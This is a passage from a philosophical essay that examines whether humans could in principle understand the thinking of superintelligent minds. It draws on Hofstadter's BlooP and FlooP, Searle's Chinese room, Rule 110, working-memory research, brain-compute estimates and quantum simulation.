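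The Ackermann function is beyond it. A simplified version takes two numbers and a level. Level 1 adds the numbers, level 2 multiplies them, level 3 raises one to the power of the other, and each later level repeats the operation of the level below it. If both numbers are 3, the first three levels give 6, 9 and 27. Level 4 gives 3 to the 27th power, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Level 5 gives 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in all.

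Level 3 needs one loop, and each later level needs one more around the others. A programmer could write a BlooP program for level 5 or level 500. But any program has a fixed number of loops, and at some level the function grows faster than anything those loops can compute. So no single BlooP program can calculate the function for every level, however much time or memory it has.

FlooP, for "free loop", removes the limit. A FlooP program can keep a list of the operations it still has to do, replace the last one with simpler ones, and repeat this until the list is empty. Nobody has to specify beforehand how many steps this will take, so the program can calculate the Ackermann function at every level. But some FlooP programs never stop.

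FlooP can calculate anything that a Turing machine can, but no FlooP program can correctly determine whether every other FlooP program will stop. GlooP was meant to be a stronger language that could solve such problems. C2 Wiki's *Bloop Floop And Gloop* describes how Hofstadter decided that GlooP is a myth if the Church–Turing thesis is true. BlooP became stronger when open-ended loops were allowed, but FlooP has no restriction left to remove.

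Sullivan applied this to minds in his post of 3 December 1996. Yudkowsky had called himself an incomplete human and described his awe when reading Hofstadter. Sullivan compared him to BlooP. Yudkowsky could see that FlooP had something he lacked, and he imagined a GlooP as far above FlooP as FlooP was above him. Sullivan compared himself to FlooP and didn't believe in GlooP. He warned Yudkowsky against extrapolating "up a damage gradient", meaning that a steady rise from impaired minds to healthy ones doesn't show that the rise continues, since it "could plateau at some universal point."

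The analogy supports Sullivan in one important way, by showing that a scale of abilities can have a top even when the steps lower down are enormous. No amount of patience would let BlooP do everything FlooP can, but no language stands above FlooP in the same way. Sullivan can therefore consistently agree that a dog will never think like a human and deny that some higher being could think in ways humans never will. When Leitl asked in 1998 whether it was presumptuous to put apes at the top of the scale, Sullivan answered that it was no more presumptuous than assuming no computer language will ever be able to do more than today's.

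Sullivan's analogy is weaker as an account of comprehension. A BlooP program can carry out any FlooP program for a number of steps fixed in advance. Suppose a FlooP program finishes a long calculation in fewer than a billion steps. Given that limit, a BlooP program can repeat the entire calculation and get the same answer. But BlooP can't run a calculation without a preset limit. This looks more like a shortage of inventiveness than of comprehension, because BlooP can retrace whatever FlooP has already done. Sullivan wanted the two languages to illustrate a difference in what minds can comprehend, but Hofstadter designed them to show a difference in which functions a program can calculate.

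Sullivan didn't claim to have proved anything. "I'm not sure that I'm right," he wrote in the same post, and he said he didn't yet know enough mathematics to appreciate a proof if there was one. He objected to how certain Yudkowsky seemed. The original essay ends with a corollary to his thesis: "'I' may never know if I'm wrong." If some truth were beyond human comprehension, it would look to a human who encountered it like something he hadn't understood yet.

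### Ahead in invention, equal in comprehension

Sullivan had conceded that Powers would be far ahead in invention, producing things that people couldn't invent "in practical time". But Sullivan held that people could still understand the results, "at least in theory at worst".

He later added that humans could invent these things too, but "it would take even longer". For mathematical proofs this is literally correct. A person could write down every possible string of symbols, starting with the shortest, and check whether each one is a valid proof. The list would eventually include any proof that a Power had found in the same system. But with an alphabet of fifty symbols, there are nearly 10¹⁷⁰ strings of a hundred symbols, and most interesting proofs are much longer.

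This makes the concession larger than it looks, because humans in Sullivan's future would depend on Powers to show them nearly everything new. His claim that humans and Powers share an area of comprehensibility applies only after a Power has explained itself or someone has obtained its program.

In the 1998 version of the essay, Sullivan also discussed whether people could keep up with events as they happened. He didn't deny that beings who think a thousand times faster might "arise and swamp us all", though he didn't think it inevitable. But he suspected that a Singularity was largely a matter of perspective. Progress bewilders people who are standing still, like hunter-gatherers who meet an industrial society, while those who cause the changes or eagerly follow them keep revising their picture of the world. He found it implausible that even they would lose track, and he thought the rest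 of humanity could come along, "although possibly not without an educational transcend." He had learned algebra at ten and calculus at thirteen without feeling especially gifted, and he remembered with horror how many years his school had spent on addition.

This claim is more optimistic than his thesis and needs different evidence. A machine can be universal however slow it is. If Powers thought a thousand times faster than humans, they would do almost three years of work in a human day, and the theory of computation gives no reason to expect that anyone could read the results in time. Better schools might help people follow ordinary human progress, but the comparison with schoolchildren provides little evidence about whether they could follow Powers.

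### Hanson and Egan on abstract thought

Hanson reached a similar conclusion to Sullivan's in the same symposium, but his argument didn't rely on simulation. Vinge had compared the gap between posthumans and humans to the gap between humans and goldfish, and Hanson thought this treated intelligence as a single scale. The best theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and much more restricted ones. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension. Hanson thought a mind that can think abstractly and knows a lot about minds can understand the general nature of many others, including far more capable ones. New minds might require new concepts, but he saw little reason to think people couldn't develop those concepts or have them explained. He pointed out how much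 researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

Understanding the general nature of a mind is a modest goal, just as people can understand the general nature of weather without being able to follow a particular storm in detail. Hanson also argued that although individuals can handle only so much complexity, humanity as a whole has no such limit, since groups already understand things that no single member does. This supports the universality claim only if a group itself can understand something. Someone who thinks understanding has to happen in one person's head could accept Hanson's point about groups and still say that no human understands those things.

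The novelist Greg Egan, whose table-leg carver had horrified Yudkowsky, gave the most vivid version of the argument. The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford interviewed him in 2008 and posted an extract as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). Blackford asked about the way science, beginning with Copernicus, keeps showing humans that they are less special than they thought. Egan replied that there is a limit to this. He believed humans have already crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing, in a certain sense, with any other being that has mastered abstract reasoning.

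He compared two of his computers, an Amiga 500 from 1988 and an iMac from 2008. He said the Amiga could do any calculation the iMac could if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. An Amiga disk held 880 kilobytes, so he would need about 1,200 disks to replace each gigabyte of the iMac's memory. Whenever the program needed something that wasn't loaded, he would find the right disk, put it in and let the machine continue. He thought the only thing the Amiga couldn't do was respond to outside events as they happened.

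Egan suspected that something broadly similar to his point about computers applies to what minds can understand, because the same basic set of general-purpose tools lies behind all minds. He thought aliens a billion years old would have plenty to tell humans, but that people could understand whatever the aliens had to say with enough patience and "a very large notebook".

Egan's claim is narrower than Sullivan's thesis in one way, since it covers only what the aliens would tell people, not everything in their heads. But his claim about the tools goes well beyond the Amiga. Turing could list the operations that a universal machine needs, but nobody has drawn up a comparable list for understanding, or shown that humans have everything on it. Egan's wording suggests that he knew this was a guess.

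The Amiga also needs somebody to load the right program. A commenter on Blackford's post pointed out that the chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka run on the same hardware, but Rybka plays about 400 rating points better, so it should score roughly 10 points out of 11 against Chessmaster. The commenter thought that intelligence likewise depends more on what a brain is running than on the brain's hardware. This gives universalists some hope, because people can learn new methods and so might learn an alien's. But a person can't load any program in the right format, as a computer can. To get from computers to minds, Egan has to assume that people can learn any way of thinking that they could carry out step by step in a notebook.

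### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch tried to remove the gap between running and understanding by starting from understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people are universal explainers, able to create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all. He defined an explanation as an account of what is there, what it does, and how and why, and said that a good one is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would ruin it. The ancient Greeks said that winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. The story would account for winter just as well if Demeter were angry instead, or if the gods were different. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans toward the sun for part of the year. Its details can't be changed so freely. It implies, for example,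 that Australia has summer while Europe has winter, and it would be wrong if Australia didn't.

On this view, which Deutsch took largely from the philosopher Karl Popper, people arrive at explanations by guessing, criticizing their guesses, and keeping the ones that survive, rather than by deriving them from observations with a fixed method. Learning from someone else works the same way. Because a student can't copy an idea directly from a teacher's head, she has to guess what idea would make sense of the teacher's words and correct the guess when it fails.

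Deutsch differs most from Sullivan on how a human would come to understand a Power. Sullivan's human works through a Power's program with a pencil, and it is hard to see how this would lead her to understand it. Deutsch's human tries to explain something puzzling that the Power has done, as a scientist would, without needing the program. If she succeeds, she understands it, because understanding something consists of having a good explanation of it. Deutsch also separates inventing from comprehending less sharply. Sullivan gave Powers a huge lead in inventing and none in comprehending, but for Deutsch comprehension is itself a creative act, and a mind that can do one can do the other.

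To explain why there should be nothing beyond a universal explainer, Deutsch described what he called the jump to universality. When people improve a system for a limited purpose, one small change sometimes lets it do everything in its field. Basic Roman numerals haven't made this jump. Their largest symbol is M, for a thousand, so writing a million takes a thousand Ms unless someone invents more symbols. Once a digit's value depends on its position, ten symbols are enough to write every whole number efficiently. A later culture could invent a faster notation, but no notation could express a whole number that ours can't. Computers made such a jump when they became programmable, and Deutsch believed that human minds had made one too.

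Deutsch rejected the suggestion that some things may be beyond human brains. If brains are merely too slow or have too little memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If no such help would ever be enough, then humans could never explain part of the world. Deutsch thought that accepting this second possibility was no better than appealing to the supernatural, as the myth of Persephone does to explain the seasons.

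Deutsch's comparison is unfair to his opponents. Persephone's story is a bad explanation because it is easy to vary. A limit on human brains would be an ordinary biological fact, and a Power might be able to explain exactly what causes it. The world would then be explicable, but not to humans. Deutsch needs a separate reason to think that humans can explain anything a Power can.

In "Beyond Reward and Punishment", his chapter in the essay collection *Possible Minds* (2019), David Deutsch argues that all thinking is computation, and that a computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial mind can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove. This is very close to Sullivan's argument and has the same weak point. A person following written rules can carry out any program, but that doesn't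 show that the person's brain can learn to think the way the program does.

Without that argument, Deutsch has to rely on the jump to universality, where the comparison with computers is incomplete. Turing specified exactly what a universal machine must be able to do and showed how to build one. Nobody has given an equally exact description of all possible explanations, so nobody can prove that human creativity covers them. The long success of science doesn't prove it either. A programmer could write new BlooP programs forever, each calculating a different function, and none of them would calculate the Ackermann function at every level. People might likewise keep finding better explanations forever and still never reach some that a Power could.

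Deutsch doesn't claim to know how the human ability works. In "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he wrote that building a machine with this ability would take a breakthrough in philosophy, because nobody has a good theory of how minds create explanations. He holds such theories to a strict test in *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he says that people who can't program something haven't understood it. By that test, he doesn't yet understand the ability he believes has no limits.

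## Whether working through a thought is understanding it

Sullivan's argument works only if a person who carries out a Power's thinking can come to understand it, but he never argued for that step. Sixteen years earlier, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) had described someone who carries out a program perfectly and understands nothing. Searle was writing about ordinary computers, but the person he described has almost the same job as Sullivan's patient human.

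### The Chinese room

Searle was attacking what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands things. His main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying or leaving a tip. People asked whether the man ate the hamburger say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a general description of what happens in restaurants.

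Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back his answers. After enough practice, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. But he doesn't know that there is a hamburger in the story, or even that it is a story.

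If the rules in the room were a Power's program, Searle would be in the same position as Egan with his very large notebook. One reader used the Chinese room to answer Egan, accusing him of equivocating over the word "we". The reader argued that even if a human spent billions of years emulating a superintelligence on paper, the Chinese room, not the human, would understand.

The objection to Egan requires only that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, which even Searle's best-known critics accept. Searle himself drew two much stronger conclusions, both of which Sullivan would have rejected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the narrow one is that programming a computer can make it appear to understand language but can't make it really understand, and the broader one is that human minds aren't computational systems at all.

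### The systems reply

Those critics argued, in what Searle called the systems reply, that the man is only one part of a system that also includes a ledger of rules, scratch paper and a stock of Chinese symbols, and that the whole system understands the story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* points out that this reply concedes the man himself does not understand it.

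Searle answered that the man could memorize the ledger, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Some of his critics replied that the man would now contain two systems, one that understood English and another that understood Chinese. Searle found this implausible, because the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

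Sullivan's claim faces a problem whether Searle or his critics are right. Either nothing in the room understands Chinese, or something does but the man still can't say in English what the story was about. A universalist who accepts the systems reply can say that a person and a notebook together form a mind that understands what the Power understands. But this mind is a copy of the Power that runs on human labor. A man who memorized the whole program could have a Power running in his head and understand its thoughts no better than before.

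In the recent *Searle's Inside Man*, Zinbiel criticizes Searle for judging one cognitive system, the room, by questioning a different one, the man who operates it. If that is a mistake, it is also a mistake to treat the room's understanding as evidence that the man understands.

However, the example doesn't show that the man could never learn Chinese, which more than a billion people speak. Searle's man only follows the rules, but a more curious one might study the symbols as he went along. The English architect Michael Ventris did something similar in 1952, when he deciphered Linear B, a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Greece, without any text that gave the same words in a known language. The American classicist Alice Kober had already found groups of words that differed only in their endings, and Ventris sorted the signs into a grid according to the patterns in which they appeared.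 He did this without knowing what the signs meant or how they sounded. Then he guessed that certain words on the tablets from Crete were the names of Cretan towns such as Knossos, and the sounds he got from those names produced Greek words elsewhere.

Ventris could do this because the tablets mentioned places he had heard of and were written in an early form of a language he could read. A human studying a Power's program might also find patterns in it, but if a concept had no connection with anything people know, she might sort the signs forever without learning what they mean.

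The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that nobody could have good grounds for calling something a language while being entirely unable to translate it, because interpreters work out what speakers mean by assuming that the speakers are right about most things. A commenter on *Interview with Greg Egan* concluded from this that if aliens think, humans can translate them. But Davidson's argument is about what an interpreter could recognize as language. A chimpanzee can't translate a lecture on calculus, yet the lecturer still means something by it. Even humans who could translate most of what a Power said might be unable to translate the rest.

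### A rule that eight cases define

Searle also thought the systems reply would make understanding far too common. He wrote that his stomach can be described as processing information, so his critics would have trouble denying that it understands things. Sullivan's argument has a similar problem with universality, because systems that nobody would expect to understand anything also have it.

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. Each cell holds a 1 or a 0, and its next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbors. That leaves eight cases:

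| Left neighbor, cell, right neighbor | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the row contains a single 1, the cell to its left has the pattern 001 and becomes 1. The cell containing the 1 has the pattern 010 and stays 1, and the cell to its right has the pattern 100 and stays 0. The next row therefore contains 11, and the following rows contain 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001.

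The physicist Stephen Wolfram suspected by 1985 that Rule 110 was universal, meaning that with the right starting row it could carry out any computation. In 1991, while writing his book *A New Kind of Science*, he set out to prove this and gave the details to an assistant, Matthew Cook. Cook's proof appeared in 2004 in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. Against a repeating background, some patterns in Rule 110 drift sideways without changing shape, and when two of them collide they may pass through each other or turn into something else. Cook arranged streams of these patterns so that their collisions carried out the steps of a very simple universal machine. The machine works on a string of 1s and 0s and cycles through a fixed list of shorter strings. At each step it deletes the first digit of its string, and if that digit was a 1, it adds the current item on the list to the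 end. Either way, it then moves on to the next item.

People generally assumed that universal systems had to be complicated, because the usual examples were practical computers and programming languages. In 1989 Kristian Lindgren and Mats Nordahl found a universal automaton of the same general type as Rule 110, but its cells could take seven values, so its rule had to cover 343 cases. Rule 110 covers eight, and Wolfram Science's *The Significance of Universality in Rule 110* counts it among the 256 simplest possible rules. Wolfram came to suspect that the threshold of universality is "remarkably easy to reach".

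If a Power's thinking is a computation, some starting row would make Rule 110 carry it out. Sullivan held that humans can follow a Power because they are universal machines, but nobody would say that the eight cases in Rule 110's table can. Someone who accepts the systems reply may say that a vast row of cells running a Power's program would understand something, but that understanding would come from the program somebody had encoded in the starting row, since the table would be the same one that turns 11 into 111.

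Chimpanzees in laboratories have learned to choose one symbol in response to another for a reward. Suppose trainers drilled a chimpanzee in the eight cases until it could fill in rows without a mistake, and gave it unlimited paper and rewards. It would then be carrying out a universal computation. Given the right starting row, it would work through a proof in calculus or the thoughts of a human brain. Sullivan agreed that a dog would never reach human-level thought in a billion years, and presumably he would have said the same of the chimpanzee. So he needed humans to have something that the drilled chimpanzee lacks, which can't be universality because the chimpanzee would have that too.

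He could answer that a person reads a new table of rules and applies it at once, while the chimpanzee has to start its training again. That difference is real and probably important, but a universal machine can run any program with one fixed table and never needs a second. Picking up new rules from instructions is a kind of flexible learning, and no theorem about Turing machines implies that a mind capable of it can learn everything.

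### What people do besides following the steps

Universalists have a stronger argument if they drop the theorem and look at what people do when they follow rules for a while. People get bored, notice regularities, name them, and find shorter ways to explain them to each other.

Someone who fills in a thousand rows of Rule 110 from a single 1 will notice that the pattern grows by one cell to the left each time and never grows to the right. She can't learn whether this will continue by filling in more rows. But she can regroup the eight cases in the rule's table into two. A 1 turns into a 0 exactly when both its neighbors are 1s, and a 0 turns into a 1 exactly when its right-hand neighbor is a 1. The last 1 on the right has a 0 beside it, so it stays a 1, and the 0s beyond it have no 1 on their right, so they stay 0s. On the left, the 0 next to the first 1 always turns into a 1, and the 0s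 farther out don't change. By studying the rule instead of running it, she now understands something about every row, including rows that nobody will ever fill in. This is much closer to what Deutsch means by explaining than to what Sullivan meant by emulating.

She hasn't understood everything about Rule 110. The rule is universal, so no single procedure can answer every question about where a starting row will lead. That limit also applies to a Power if its thinking is a computation.

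People can do the same with a long proof. If you raise any whole number to the fifth power and subtract the original number, the result is always a multiple of 30. For example, 7⁵ − 7 = 16,800, which is 30 × 560. You can prove this by testing every number from 0 to 29, because whether the result is a multiple of 30 depends only on the remainder when the original number is divided by 30. The last line of the proof is 29⁵ − 29 = 20,511,120 = 30 × 683,704. A reader who checks all thirty lines has followed a complete proof and still doesn't know why the result is always a multiple of 30. *Understanding Understanding* (2021), a blog post about Searle's argument and related puzzles, likewise says that although mathematicians understand things, a proof isn't based on what they understand.

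Now write the result as a product. If n is the starting number, then n⁵ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1) × (n² + 1). With 7, that is 6 × 7 × 8 × 50. The proof then breaks into four lemmas, small results that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger one:

1. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the product is a multiple of 2.
2. One of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3, so the product is too.
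3. The product is a multiple of 5. If none of the first three factors is, then n is 2 more or 2 less than a multiple of 5. Its square is then 4 more than a multiple of 5, which makes n² + 1 a multiple of 5.
4. Any number that is a multiple of 2, 3 and 5 is a multiple of 30, because these are different primes.

Once the reader is sure of a lemma, she can forget the proof and keep the result, so she never has to think about more than a few things at a time. At the end she can see where the 30 comes from. She also has a good idea of what to try next, which she wouldn't get from the thirty lines of arithmetic. With seventh powers, the answer is always a multiple of 42, which is 2 × 3 × 7.

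The proof of Cook's theorem has changed in a similar way. Richard (2008) observed that Cook had no formal way to describe the moving patterns, so he needed long and complex combinatorial arguments to prove they behaved as he expected. Richard used a new formalism for such patterns to give a complete, higher-level proof without those arguments, which a reader could follow in terms of collisions.

These cases support the universalist much better than the Amiga does. A person who rewrites a proof as lemmas understands more than she did, and the understanding is clearly her own. But both examples split easily into parts. The absolute version of the universality claim requires every idea that any mind can grasp to split into parts small enough for a human, with connections between them that are also simple enough. Nobody has yet found such a division for some proofs, including some by computer.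 Somebody may, but success with other proofs doesn't guarantee it.

### How much fits in a human head

Psychologists have measured the capacity of working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. In 1956 George Miller observed that people can usually repeat back about seven items, such as digits or words. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed later experiments and put the limit closer to four when people can't rehearse or group the items.

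What counts as an item depends on what the person already knows. Psychologists use the word "chunk" for a group that someone treats as one item, like the castled king in the chess master's position. K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported in 1980 on a student who practiced remembering digits for more than 230 hours over about a year and a half. He could repeat 7 digits at the start and 79 by the end. He was a keen runner and turned groups of digits into running times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he combined these groups into larger ones.

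When the researchers gave the student letters instead of digits, he could remember only about six. He had learned many chunks for digits, but he could keep only about as many unfamiliar items in mind as before. A universalist can take encouragement from his success with digits, since it means that a small working memory doesn't fix how much material a person can handle. But somebody has to find chunks that suit the material, and running times worked for the student because he already knew what they meant.

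Chunking also helps only when a person can ignore what is inside the chunk. The proof about 30 is easy because the fourth lemma uses only the results of the other three. Chunking is harder when every part affects how every other part behaves, as in the dense programs that Yudkowsky imagined a Power writing.

In 2005, the Australian psychologist Graeme Halford and three colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which several factors interacted. Suppose that a drug helps women more than men. That relation involves two factors, the drug and the patient's sex. If the gap between women and men is wider among older patients, the relation involves three. If the gap widens with age more among smokers than among nonsmokers, it involves four. Halford's team chose problems of this type because people can't easily break them into smaller ones. Participants were slower and less accurate with four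 factors than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that four factors is about the most that people can process together.

The information was in the graphs, so forgetting doesn't fully explain the participants' trouble. This fits an objection from Harald Striepe, another commenter on the Egan interview, who argued that conscious understanding requires modeling several things at once, and that this is different from carrying out one stream of steps.

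Someone with a pencil can work through five factors, though. If each factor has two possible values, there are 32 averages to compare. She subtracts them in pairs to get 16 differences, subtracts those in pairs to get 8, and carries on until one number remains. This takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. She can then say correctly whether the fifth factor makes a difference and how much.

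It is harder to say whether she understands the relation. She may know only that the final number is positive, like the reader who has checked thirty lines of arithmetic. Or she may keep working with such data until some of the combinations become as familiar as running times were to the student. Halford's experiment doesn't settle which would happen, because it tested people on the problems as presented, without years of practice. No experiment has tested anyone for as long as Sullivan and Egan had in mind. Psychologists have found a severe limit on how much people can relate at once and a powerful way around it for some kinds of material, but they haven't found that this method works for every kind.

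### Who "we" are

Sullivan wrote about every undamaged human being, while Egan wrote that "we" could come to grips with whatever the aliens had to say. The claim changes a good deal depending on who has to understand.

One person without tools is the least promising candidate, and nobody in the dispute defended this option. A notebook can help her do much better in two different ways. It can store lemmas she has proved, so that she can look them up again, or it can store the state of a program whose meaning she doesn't know.

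The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that some notebooks are literally part of a person's mind. They described a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address in his notebook, as other people would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. If they are right, understanding doesn't have to fit inside a skull, which weakens Yudkowsky's argument from the number of synapses in a brain. But Otto knows what each entry means when he reads it. Someone who owned a Power's program would learn from a page of it only which symbol to write next, even if the page counted as part of her mind.

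A civilization can divide the work of thinking something through among many people. Mathematicians have a complete list of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. The proof that the list is complete runs to more than ten thousand pages, in several hundred papers by about a hundred mathematicians. Very few people have ever understood all of it, and specialists have spent decades writing a shorter version, partly because they worry that those people will die before anyone replaces them. It seems fair to say that mathematicians as a group understand the theorem, since each part had an author who knew why it was true and could explain it to others. A billion clerks passing symbols to each other would not understand it in this way, because, as in the Chinese room, none of them would need to know what the symbols meant.

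If a group can understand something that none of its members does, then Sullivan and Yudkowsky could both be right. Humanity might be able to understand anything a Power can, even if the Power had some thoughts that no single human could ever grasp.

Deutsch accepted that people could use computers to make up for slow brains and small memories, and it is hard to find a principled limit to such enhancement. A computer that stores notes or checks arithmetic leaves the understanding to its user, while extra working memory or a new brain region for perceiving code would change what the user could understand. Yudkowsky could agree that a person with such additions might follow a Power's thinking, because he had already said that some insights need a better brain. Vinge even listed close links between people and machines among the ways that superhuman intelligence might arise. If someone enhanced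 to that point still counts as human, then humans can certainly understand what Powers think, because some humans will be Powers.

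## Whether limits of time and memory are limits of understanding

Sullivan's claim was about people as they are now, with a pencil and plenty of paper. Yudkowsky conceded that such a person could simulate a Power in "billions of years of labor", and the two argued about what that would prove. Neither worked out how much thinking that labor would reproduce.

### Half a minute in a billion years

The answer depends on how much calculating a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetical operations a second are enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. A rough calculation gives the same figure. If each of a brain's 10¹⁴ or so synapses passes on a signal about once a second,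 and working out each signal's effect takes ten operations, the total is 10¹⁵ operations a second.

A person doing one operation a second without stopping would complete about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations in a billion years, which is equivalent to 32 seconds of one brain's activity. If a Power's mind were a million times larger, the same billion years of work would reproduce 32 microseconds of its activity.

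These numbers are very uncertain. Carlsmith found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible, so the billion years might yield anywhere from 53 minutes of human thought to a third of a second. He put the chance that a brain needs more than 10²¹ operations a second at less than one in ten. If it does need more, a billion years would yield less than 32 microseconds of even an ordinary person's thought. One operation a second is also optimistic, because a typical operation multiplies two numbers of about seven digits, which takes most people several minutes by hand.

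If eight billion people could divide the work perfectly, each doing one operation a second, they would need about 35 hours to reproduce one second of a single brain's activity. Reproducing one second of the mind a million times larger would take them about 4,000 years.

Computers would help much more. Carlsmith mentions Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that can do about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. It could finish the billion years of pencil work in less than a tenth of a second. Deutsch's answer to slow brains is to use computers, and it's a good answer as far as speed goes. But nobody would have followed the steps. The person would have a printout, and whatever she understood would come from studying it in some way other than following each step.

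In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made an argument much like Sullivan's. He could believe in superintelligent machines, but doubted that they would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs. Above a certain threshold, every computer can simulate every other, so he thought people could still understand a history made by faster minds, if only in "extreme slow motion". His example was a human who thought ten thousand times faster than normal. An ordinary person would need about fourteen months to think through an hour of that human's thoughts.

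The slower thinker needs only fourteen months because both of them have human brains, so she can think the same thoughts in the ordinary way. If the other mind had a different design, she might have to work through its computations with a pencil. At that speed, one second of a human-sized mind's thinking would take her 32 million years.

### The size of the notebook

Memory is a limit as well as time, because a brain without a notebook isn't a universal machine. Suppose a device with three switches has to read a row of opening brackets followed by closing brackets and determine whether there are equally many of each. Three switches have only eight settings, so if the device can read anywhere from one to nine opening brackets, at least two of those counts must leave it in the same setting. If those counts are two and nine, the device will give the same answer for two opening brackets followed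 by two closing ones as for nine followed by two, and one of those answers will be wrong. More switches would let it handle longer rows, but it would still fail on some. A Turing machine can avoid this mistake by keeping a tally on its unlimited tape.

Computer scientists call a device with a fixed number of settings a finite automaton. Part of Aaronson's argument was that no kind of computer is as far above Turing machines as Turing machines are above finite automata. But a brain has a finite number of settings too, so a human without paper is on the wrong side of that gap. (Strictly speaking, so is any Power that fits inside the universe. It just has far more switches.)

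The notebook would have to be enormous. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strength of every connection in his large brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. At 2,000 characters a page and 500 pages a book, 10,000 terabytes would fill ten billion books, which on a single shelf would reach more than three-quarters of the way to the Moon. Walking from one randomly chosen book to another would take over two years on average. Even one computational step a second would therefore require the right page to be always within reach.

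*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, imagines an ant with billions of years to live and galaxies of notebooks. The ant might be able to understand human civilization, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. Branwen also asks how the ant became able to use the notebooks well. That question is less of a problem for humans, who invented notebooks and decide what to write in them.

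Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar who was skeptical of the Singularity, thought that one human mind couldn't fully understand even one other, because of the amount of information involved. Suppose each mind consisted of ten on-off switches, which have 1,024 possible settings. You would need all ten of your switches to record how someone else's were set, leaving none to think with. Similarly, your brain can't hold a complete record of another person's unless theirs has regularities that allow a much shorter description.

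A person can nevertheless understand their sister fairly well with a rough model of what she wants and how she usually reacts, which leaves out nearly everything her neurons are doing. A Power couldn't hold a complete record of itself or of another Power its own size. But if understanding a mind required such a record, no mind would ever have understood another equally complex one. Szabo's point rules out complete descriptions, but it leaves open whether a Power's ideas could be understood from a summary.

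### Nielsen's quantum computers

On 22 July 1998, Nielsen objected that an ordinary computer might need more than the whole universe to simulate a modest quantum computer. His objection is based on the fact that quantum computers store information in qubits.

Measuring two qubits gives one of four readings: 00, 01, 10 or 11. To describe the qubits before measurement, a physicist needs a number, called an amplitude, for each possible reading. Three qubits need eight amplitudes, and each further qubit doubles the number. Fifty qubits need about 10¹⁵, which would take someone 36 million years to write down at one a second. Three hundred qubits need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe.

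A person can do the calculation without storing all the amplitudes. Suppose a qubit starts at 0 and goes twice through an operation that gives it an even chance of reading 0 or 1. Two routes lead to 1, one through 0 and one through 1, with amplitudes of ½ and −½. These add up to zero, so the qubit never ends at 1. The two routes to 0 have amplitudes of ½ each, so it always ends there. A person can work out one route at a time, keep a running total and erase everything else. She needs only a modest amount of paper because she can reuse it. But each further operation of this kind doubles the number of routes, and time, unlike memory, can't be reused, as Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*.

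The obstacle is therefore efficiency. An ordinary computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can, so Nielsen did not dispute the Church–Turing thesis. He called his argument plausible but not watertight. It is still unproven, because nobody has ruled out an undiscovered fast method for ordinary computers.

Hanson asked Nielsen whether this was the relevant sense of "incomprehensible". The next day Nielsen answered that he didn't think it was, and gave an example. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor found a way to factor large numbers on a quantum computer, although nobody had a machine that could run it on such numbers. As far as anyone knows, no human could efficiently follow what the machine would do, but a human invented the method and proved that it works.

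The idea behind it is easy to try on a small number such as 21. Start with 1 and keep doubling, but whenever the result is larger than 21, keep only the remainder after dividing by 21. You get 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and then 1 again, so the cycle has six steps. This means that 2⁶ − 1 is a multiple of 21. It is also equal to (2³ − 1) × (2³ + 1), which is 7 × 9. Since 21 divides that product but doesn't divide either 7 or 9, it must share a factor with each of them. Those factors are 7 and 3. (For some numbers the trick fails, and you have to start again by multiplying by something other than 2.)

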